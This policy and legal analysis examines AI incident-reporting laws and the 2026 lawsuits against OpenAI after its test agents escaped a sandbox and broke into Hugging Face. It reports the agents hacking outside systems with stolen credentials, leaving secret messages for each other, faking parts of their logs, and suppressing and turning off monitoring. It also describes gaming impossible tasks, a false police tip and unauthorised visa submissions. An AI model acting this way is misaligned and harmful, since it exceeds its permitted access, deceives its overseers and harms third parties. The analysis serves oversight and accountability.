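Some press accounts have missed this category, including KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which describes the duty as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Only the other three categories require such harm. KQED also reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only when the test was meant to provoke the deception. If a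 model injured someone during a test, the developer would still have to report it.

The deception category is also the main reason the act's emergency deadline is useful. A developer normally has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, but must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and every category except deception requires that somebody has already been harmed, so only deception can require a warning before anyone is.

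### How the definition became narrower

Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have covered many more near misses. It would have required developers to report certain events within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

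Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Newsom had commissioned after the veto. In July 2025 its definition was still fairly broad, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). By September the bill had nearly reached its final form:

| Category | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, modification or theft | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
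| Catastrophic risk | Harm from a risk to more than 100 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | Harm from a risk to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Causing death, injury, or damage to money or property | Causing death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

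Under the July version, the theft of a model's weights was reportable as soon as the developer discovered it. Such a theft is a good example of a precursor, because the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards but may not hurt anyone for months. Under the enacted version, the developer doesn't have to report the theft unless someone gets hurt.

In its September analysis, the same committee explained that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The changes included limiting "certain categories" of incident to those that actually cause harm, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weaker bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Another change broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by halving the number of people who must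 be at risk.

Supporters continued to describe the duty in broad terms. A press release from California State Senator Wiener's office lists major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model as examples of what companies must report, but omits the requirement that someone be injured first. A reader would reasonably have expected the escape of OpenAI's agents to be reportable.

### Why California did not require a report

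Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the July event "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In the site's account, neither of them said which part of the definition the event failed to meet.

Three of the categories are easy to rule out. The agents escaped OpenAI's control but injured nobody, so the event was not a reportable loss of control. A reportable incident involving model weights also requires an injury. The agents did carry out an unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the ways a catastrophic risk can arise, but the damage to Hugging Face seems to have been far below $1 billion.

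The deception category is harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local's account of the independent investigation, the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. OpenAI had designed the evaluation, with the usual safety filters switched off, to measure how well its models could hack, not whether they would falsify logs. The company could argue that testing a model's hacking means prompting it to defeat any security it meets, including its own developer's, but that is a strained reading of "designed to elicit this behavior".

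The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state's best reason for treating the event as not reportable is probably that the deception didn't meet this requirement, but that is a matter of judgement. Suppose an expert had put the chance of a billion-dollar attack by escaped agents at one in 10,000 a year, and raised it to one in 1,000 after reading about what happened in July. The risk would be ten times as large but still small. SB 53 has no numerical threshold like the NRC's, so officials could disagree in good faith about whether the increase is material.

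The state's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the absence of injuries is not enough to support it. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the event. The July 2025 version of SB 53 probably would have too. Its deception category did not require an increase in catastrophic risk. That version also covered a loss of control that damaged property, and the damage might include the cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems.

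The developer makes the first decision about whether an event qualifies, and SB 53 gives it a reason to decide that the event does not. A report must explain why the incident qualifies, so a developer reporting a deception incident would have to write that its own model had demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A factory manager who is unsure whether a burst pressure vessel qualifies can send HSE a form as a precaution without admitting much, but an AI developer that reports as a precaution makes a written statement that opposing lawyers would want to use against it.

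Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A lack of reports does not show whether companies are complying, because a company sends in nothing both when it has had no critical safety incident and when it has decided not to call an event critical.

### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* went through a similar change. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It required developers to report a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour and critical failures of its controls if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The agents' escape would have had a good chance of meeting that test.

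Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which became law in 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White, the amended act brings some key definitions into line with California's. It now uses the term "critical safety incident" and follows California's definition. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. If it had been in force in July, the argument about OpenAI's agents would have been much the same in New York as in California.

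The amendments also narrowed the group of companies with the most duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the law now defines a "large frontier developer" by revenue instead of computing power. But New York kept its shorter deadline. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that legislators kept the 72-hour rule in negotiations but dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections.

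A shorter deadline helps only if the event is reportable and the developer has noticed it. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A 15-day deadline counted from discovery would not have started until more than two months after the event.

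Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Any state that adopts California's definition will have the same gap in its law.

### What the European rules cover

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss, which could have led to one of these results but didn't, does not count. However, a breach of fundamental rights counts even if nobody is physically injured. For example, if an AI system unlawfully rejected job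 applicants because of their ethnicity, that would be a serious incident even if the employer noticed and hired them the next day.

Once the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems take effect, Article 73 will require providers of these systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and policing. Article 73 would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which were in a company's internal test and were not a high-risk product on the European market.

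Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out how companies can comply. It includes a deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights. That category fits the July event better than anything in the Californian definition, although a lawyer could argue that a breach must still cause one of the Act's four results before anyone has to report it.

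OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy institute GovAI. It may not have been required to, since a company facing a possible fine may notify first and argue about the definition later. Still, EU regulators received notice of an event that officials in OpenAI's home state considered outside the state's law.

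The code mentions near misses only as background to reports of serious incidents. A company that reports a serious incident should include any related patterns it has found, such as data on earlier near misses. A regulator would therefore learn about those near misses only after a serious incident had happened.

### Definitions that include near misses

The widest official definition of an AI incident in the United States comes from voluntary federal guidance. In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, introduced the term "control incident". A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise limits set by its operator, whether or not this affects anyone outside the company.

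OpenAI's agents meet this definition. They had instructions to hack within a test, but not to leave it or to attack another company. The definition also covers less alarming events. In a case Hoefer describes, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over the summer. The department processed none of them. Nobody was hurt or deceived, so SB 53 would not apply, but the model had crossed a limit that its operator thought was in place.

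If a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the event is not primarily a control incident, because the agent was following someone's instructions. Inspectors comparing the number of control incidents at two companies should therefore consider that a company with few may still be dangerous if its agents are easy to trick.

The agencies also define a "control near-miss", an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. A control near-miss is further from injury than a near miss in other industries. The visa applications, for example, were a control incident but would be at most a near miss in the ordinary sense. A control near-miss might be an agent that tried to reach the State Department's website but was blocked by a firewall. The equivalent in the crane yard would be reporting every pin that an inspector replaced in time.

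The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a similarly broad category. It calls an event that leads to harm an "AI incident", and an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one an "AI hazard". A hazard can be a near miss or a dangerous condition in which nothing has yet happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. The July event would qualify for both, but neither obliges anyone to report it. Both record what has become public, so they are a poor source for near misses inside a laboratory.

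### Who may read a report and who may use it

The rules that impose duties or commitments differ in who receives the reports and how quickly:

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Limit on use against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to another suitable authority if danger is imminent | None in the reporting section |
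| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | None |
| EU code of practice | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harm | None |

All four offer some confidentiality. California exempts the reports from its Public Records Act, so OES can refuse to give them to journalists. New York modelled its reporting section on California's and will probably treat reports the same way. EU regulators must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive under the AI Act.

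An exemption from public-records requests limits what an agency must give the public, but it does not make a report inadmissible in court. That would require a rule of evidence like the one in CIRCIA, the American law on cyber incidents. SB 53's reporting section contains no such rule.

Suppose a developer tells OES that its model falsified logs and that nobody had checked them for a month. A newspaper cannot obtain the report through a public records request, but OES may send it to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature and the federal government. California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, could use the report as evidence that the developer had broken its published safety plan. An American court would normally admit the report because it is the developer's own statement.

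A company suing the developer could also demand the developer's copy during discovery. The Public Records Act expressly does not affect litigants' discovery rights. A state agency can sometimes claim a privilege for information it received in confidence, but the privilege belongs to the agency, so it would not protect the developer if the agency wanted to use the report. IRMI, an insurance research company, notes that private individuals cannot sue under New York's act. They could still use a report as evidence in a claim under another law, such as negligence.

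Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page with the state's reporting portal, invites developers and the public to submit reports "confidentially". An engineer at a developer might take that word to promise more protection than the statute provides. Confidential reporting protects a company from embarrassment, but the company can still be prosecuted. NASA's system, by contrast, lets the public learn about dangerous events without exposing the pilots who reported them.

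It also limits what other developers and researchers can learn. From January 2027, OES must give the legislature and governor an annual summary of incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, notes that companies can also have trade secrets removed from what legislators see. Few companies train frontier models, so a summary detailed enough to be useful may reveal which company was involved in an incident.

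### Proposals for near-miss reports

After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

GovAI's brief, which contains the most detailed proposals, recommends that legislators require developers to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and to preserve specified data about them. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious events. OpenAI let in outside investigators after July, but Mission Local reports that they had to agree not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, a condition that a factory owner could not set for an HSE inspector.

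One objection is that regulators would receive too many reports. A company running thousands of agents may block forbidden actions many times a day, and each block might count as a control near-miss. The NRC's contractors discard most of the reports they screen, even though those reports come from nuclear plants with decades of experience in deciding what to report. California has no comparable group of analysts. Companies that monitor their agents closely would also report more events than careless ones, so a simple count would make the careful companies look worse.

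Legislators could list reportable events by name, as Schedule 2 of RIDDOR does. The list could include any case where an agent in an isolated test reaches the open internet or uses credentials that its operator did not give it. The July event would have qualified on both counts. Engineers would not need to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and the company would not have to describe its own model as a catastrophic risk. But such a list would soon be out of date. HSE's list still omits tunnels that flood, even though tunnelling has changed much more slowly than AI.

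Another objection is that these proposals concentrate on the largest models. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that smaller, publicly available models also need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If those models fell below the 10²⁶ threshold, California would only encourage their developers to report incidents, and the developer of a freely available model might never hear of one.

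### Safe harbours for developers that report

GovAI also suggests testing safe harbours, which would protect developers that report early and candidly from some legal consequences. The White House appears to favour the idea. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page run by the software company Emergent, reports that President Trump's AI task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents.

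Hoefer notes that AI developers, like companies in other industries, may give plaintiffs or prosecutors evidence when they report candidly. A safe harbour would reduce that risk, but a wide one would also let a company run a reckless test and avoid a penalty by reporting the result promptly. Hugging Face, for example, would have reason to object if OpenAI could remove its liability for breaking in by reporting it.

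Protection is most useful for events that would otherwise stay hidden. It would have achieved little in July, because Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Protection would be more useful for an event that never leaves the developer's own computers, such as an agent falsifying its logs and getting caught. A report of that may be the best warning the authorities could get of an event like July's.

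A narrow safe harbour could bar authorities from using the report itself but let them use the agents' logs, as American aviation law does with pilots' reports and radar. It could also exclude developers that report late or leave out important facts. Access to logs would still help authorities less than radar does in aviation, because the FAA has its own radar, while an AI developer usually holds the only copy of the logs. The safe harbour would therefore need GovAI's rule on preserving data, and regulators would need the power to demand that data.

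*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that AI companies instead report incidents to an insurer they jointly own. The insurer would set safety standards and have members review each other's incidents. Members could lose money if one of them were careless, and they might tell an insurer things they would not tell a prosecutor. But they are also competitors and may not want rivals to study their failures. A court could probably still order the insurer to hand over its files unless legislators protected them.

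### What may change in 2027

California is the most likely state to widen its definition soon. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom's office published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) links these recommendations to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests. The recommendations will need legislation, but Newsom has already signed two laws that create a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a register of AI auditors, who may find events that developers have not reported.

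SB 53 provides for annual recommendations on updating the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, but not its definition of a critical safety incident. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the act's purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In July the evidence came from the companies involved and from outside investigators, and none of it came through SB 53's reporting duty.

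Federal reporting remains voluntary in practice. According to Hoefer, the White House task force said in October that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents, and it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law to back up that demand. If a federal standard emerges, OES can let developers follow it instead of California's rules, provided it is at least substantially equivalent.

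## AI incidents as evidence in the 2026 lawsuits against developers

California's emergency services office concluded that the July break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in anyway, under older, broader laws on public nuisance and unfair competition.

The break-in was an incident rather than a near miss, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company and took some of its data. Bonta also uses it as a prosecutor would use a near miss, as evidence that OpenAI's testing could do much greater harm. Similarly, if a crane's jib fell on a neighbour's empty parked car, the crane's owner would have to pay for the damage, and an inspector would still want to know how likely it was that someone could have been inside.

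### What happened in July 2026

Most of what the public knows comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had turned off the usual safety filters to see their full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part.

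Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat. METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a server that supplied them with software. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

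The agents got onto the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own programs on 41 of its dataset servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its network and downloaded four private collections of code. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for the answers. A repeat would be more likely if METR is right, because a developer can move the answers somewhere safer, but every test needs some method of scoring.

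METR's account has limits that would matter to a court. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work. That scope left out the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

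They also found that agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The state's experts would presumably want to check this against the original logs, since those are the main record of what the agents did.

### What California has to prove

California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which develops the models. This is a civil case, so the state only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. It has not yet proved any of them.

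The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists examples of each. The state argues that the testing is unlawful because it creates a public nuisance, and that it is unfair to develop highly capable models without safeguards that match the risk. It also argues that OpenAI's public statements about safety and its agents' use of stolen credentials are fraudulent.

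The claim about public statements may be the easiest to prove. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Attorney General Bonta also alleges that the company did not set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted news report *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If OpenAI made those promises, the state can compare them with what happened in July without estimating the probability of a disaster. Exolum's policy on suspected leaks helped HSE in a similar way.

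The nuisance claim depends more on risk. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as, among other things, something that is injurious to health or obstructs the free use of property, and a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons". Fear of a future accident may not be enough. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), a California appeal court rejected a private nuisance claim by neighbours of an airport's fuel tanks who feared an explosion. A state suing on behalf of the public is in a different position, but OpenAI could still argue that Bonta is asking the court to act on fear. The attack on Hugging Face makes that argument harder, because the agents actually interfered with somebody else's property.

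OpenAI itself supplied much of the evidence for the state's three main points:

| What the state wants to prove | Main allegation | What OpenAI has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The testing is dangerous | OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times | The figure itself, which it gave to the Attorney General's office |
| OpenAI could have foreseen the attack | It ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks | Dates and details of several warnings, in its technical report |
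| Its safeguards were inadequate | It learned of the attack days later | The dates of its alerts and of its contacts with Hugging Face |

METR's report is harder to use in court than OpenAI's own statements, because the investigators do not speak for the company. The state might have to call them as witnesses.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. He also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, or $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that, according to Headwaters Wire, the state says the agents took in July. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order restricting how it tests models could easily matter more than either sum.

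### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". To prove that OpenAI ignored a warning, he needs evidence of what its staff knew at the time, as well as what the agents were doing. OpenAI's technical report contains some of both:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet and used other people's Hugging Face credentials | At about this time, a team saw signs of messages between agents and of forbidden internet access |
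| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared software server | Traced an alert to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Used the server so heavily that it stopped working | Discovered the takeover, blocked the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Found another way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Took control of some of OpenAI's research systems | Investigated an alert and found the connection to Hugging Face |

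The events of 26 May show that the risk existed six weeks before the attack, because agents were already misusing strangers' accounts. But OpenAI pieced together this activity in a later investigation and does not report that anyone knew about the credentials in May. It also has no evidence that the activity was connected to the July break-in.

The decision on 27 June is more damaging. Staff investigating the alert found that agents were exchanging messages through the server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. This advice may have been defensible, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack, and hacking inside the research network could have looked like part of the test. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand on 5 and 6 July that the agents had a message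 board. The state will want to know why the information had not reached them after more than a week.

OpenAI's best argument is that it responded in July. It took the damaged server offline, fixed what it had found and told the server's developer about the flaw. The agents got out again the day after cyber tests resumed, but they used a different flaw that nobody had known about. Bonta can reply that OpenAI did not need to predict the particular flaw. It was testing agents on their ability to find unknown flaws, and it had just learned that some agents would use that ability to get out of the test.

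OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The weight of that concession as evidence depends on how many other alerts its staff had received. One wrong decision in June would be understandable if they had investigated hundreds of alerts that spring and correctly dismissed nearly all of them, but it would look careless if such alerts were rare. OpenAI's report does not give the number, so the state would need to obtain the alert records.

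The evidence of late detection is simpler. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm on 19 July, but only about the agents' activity on OpenAI's internal systems. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found credentials that Hugging Face recognised as stolen.

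Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its report, however, OpenAI partly credits its own monitoring. In both versions, OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after the attack had ended.

### What 80 losses of control prove

OpenAI's technical report describes the July incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. According to the complaint, the company has since told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. This is good evidence that the sandbox did not reliably contain the agents, but much weaker evidence of how likely a disaster is, because the events may differ greatly in kind and severity.

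In the General Motors case, the government counted failures of one type of wheel, whereas OpenAI's agents reached, or tried to reach, many kinds of targets. Bonta mentions code databases, public information websites, foreign government databases of health information, and OpenAI's own systems. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) adds American government agencies, schools and small businesses. According to Mills' *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (2026), some of the incidents involved access to personal information.

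The events' causes matter more than their targets. If 30 of the escapes used the same hole in the same server, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 30, and OpenAI could argue that removing the server had removed the danger. If the agents found 30 different holes, OpenAI's position would be worse, because closing any one of them would have left the other 29 open.

To get a court order about future testing, the state also has to show that the danger continues. Bonta writes that OpenAI and others have "identified similar attacks" since July, but these could include attacks that happened earlier and were discovered only once people knew what to look for. An escape in September would be evidence of whether OpenAI's new safeguards work, while an escape in June that OpenAI discovered in September would not. NHTSA likewise needed to know when incidents happened to judge Waymo's software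 update.

The number of runs is also missing. METR's figures allow a rough estimate for July. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, then no more than 6% joined the message board and no more than 3.5% attacked Hugging Face. There is no similar figure for the 80 events. OpenAI has searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour, but the 80 events may not all have come from those runs. If they came from a million runs, the rate would be one in 12,500. Even at that low rate, the next million runs would be expected to produce another 80.

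The count also depends on how hard OpenAI looked. Since July, it has reviewed old runs with better methods, so it will have found incidents that a less thorough company would have missed. The true total may still be higher than 80.

OpenAI could point out that it has had 80 escapes without a catastrophe. Suppose that none of them seriously injured anyone, and that each escape independently has the same chance of doing so. If that chance were one in 100, a company would have 80 escapes without a serious injury about 45% of the time, compared with about 92% if it were one in 1,000. A record of 80 harmless escapes is therefore only weak evidence for the lower chance over the higher one. It is good evidence against a chance as high as one in 20, which would produce such a record less than 2% of the time.

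Even that calculation assumes that the next 80 escapes will resemble the last 80. OpenAI expects its models to become more capable and has written that July's agents showed they could "successfully attack hardened production environments". Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. A court could give some weight to this informed opinion about where the technology is heading, but the number of past escapes would not be enough to support it.

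### Testing with the safeguards switched off

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections while it trains and tests models. OpenAI agrees that the usual filters were off in July, but argues that this means the results do not reflect how its products behave. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

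This is useful evidence against a claim that an ordinary ChatGPT user could have set off the attack. It does not answer Bonta's main complaint, which is about the tests, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test. It may even help him, because it suggests that OpenAI already had precautions that would have made the attack much less likely.

OpenAI can reply that some of those precautions would have spoiled the test, because testers can't measure how well a model could hack if it refuses to try. Engineers similarly test a crane with more weight than it will lift in service, and this isn't considered reckless if they clear the area first. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could justifiably turn off the filters if the sandbox was strong enough to contain whatever the models might then do. The company now says that no single control should be assumed to be fully robust, which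 is roughly what the state would have wanted it to conclude in May.

The reply is also less convincing for some precautions than for others. Instructions to stay within the test, or a reviewer that blocked only actions aimed at outside systems, might not have changed the measurement much. The court would need expert testimony on whether OpenAI could have used either precaution without distorting the results.

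Bonta also uses evidence that didn't come from tests. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an Associated Press report, writes that he relies on a disclosure OpenAI made in October. The company had found that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If those agents had their normal safeguards, OpenAI can't blame the problem on test conditions.

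### Whether OpenAI withheld information

OpenAI has publicly replied that it has been open about the problem and that the state is singling it out. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes a spokesperson who said the company had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. The spokesperson described the problem as one "that's been identified by every major AI lab".

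California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI has obstructed his investigation. His office announced a formal investigation in August and, as part of it, served a subpoena on 30 September. In the complaint, he says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to Focal News, the state says OpenAI has disclosed only 28 of the 80 or more incidents.

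Both sides could be right. OpenAI has published far more about the Hugging Face attack, including the embarrassing decision on 27 June, than companies usually do about their own failures. It may also have told the state very little about the other incidents. A detailed account of one event, chosen because it was already public, doesn't show how serious the others were. If the state is right about the subpoenas, OpenAI has kept it from measuring the size of the risk that the state is asking the court to judge.

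OpenAI may have legitimate grounds for withholding some material. Its lawyers hired the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike to help with the investigation, so OpenAI may claim legal privilege over CrowdStrike's working papers. Privilege would not normally cover the agents' logs, which OpenAI's systems created before any lawyer was involved.

The claim about other laboratories has some support. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar escapes and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. This does not help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because if agents at every laboratory try to escape from tests, OpenAI had more reason to expect it from its own. It is more useful for arguing that OpenAI behaved reasonably, since a court may hesitate to condemn a company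 for failing to solve a problem that nobody has solved. Bonta would then have to show that OpenAI should have tested more cautiously until the problem was solved.

OpenAI has a better complaint about incentives, since a company that never counted its losses of control could not have given Bonta the figure of 80. METR was worried about incentives before he sued. In its report, it acknowledges that publishing the findings might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this concern affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but it may have worded some of them more gently than it otherwise would have.

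The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusation about "red flags" in his newsletter on 22 November, but mentions no new court filing. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer is not due before mid-December.

### The demand from 15 states

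Other states had already acted in August. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that Pennsylvania had joined a coalition of 15 states whose attorneys general demanded that OpenAI account for the attack and preserve evidence.

That demand was sensible because containing an intrusion can destroy the evidence of it. On 20 July OpenAI began wiping compromised machines, deleting accounts the agents had created and rebuilding whole systems. A security team has to do this quickly to lock an intruder out. OpenAI reports that it preserved the storage of the server it took offline on 5 July, but outsiders cannot check what it preserved from the other machines.

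The coalition wrongly, or at least loosely, said in its statement that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. According to OpenAI, the model that led the attack was an internal prototype that only a few of its staff used. The distinction matters in court because many AI safety rules apply when a company releases a model, and this attack happened before any release.

### The nonprofits' suit

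On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. They rely on the Unfair Competition Law and want a court order rather than money. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want to halt further development.

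The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack. The nonprofits then cite reports that developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other cyberattacks and losses of control. Their first examples are an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts.

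These events differ widely in seriousness. Getting past a paywall is a minor wrong, whereas a false tip in a murder case could put an innocent person under suspicion. The attempt on the library may have done no harm. A total in the thousands that includes all of them would be several dozen times as large as California's figure for OpenAI, but the danger would not necessarily be that much greater.

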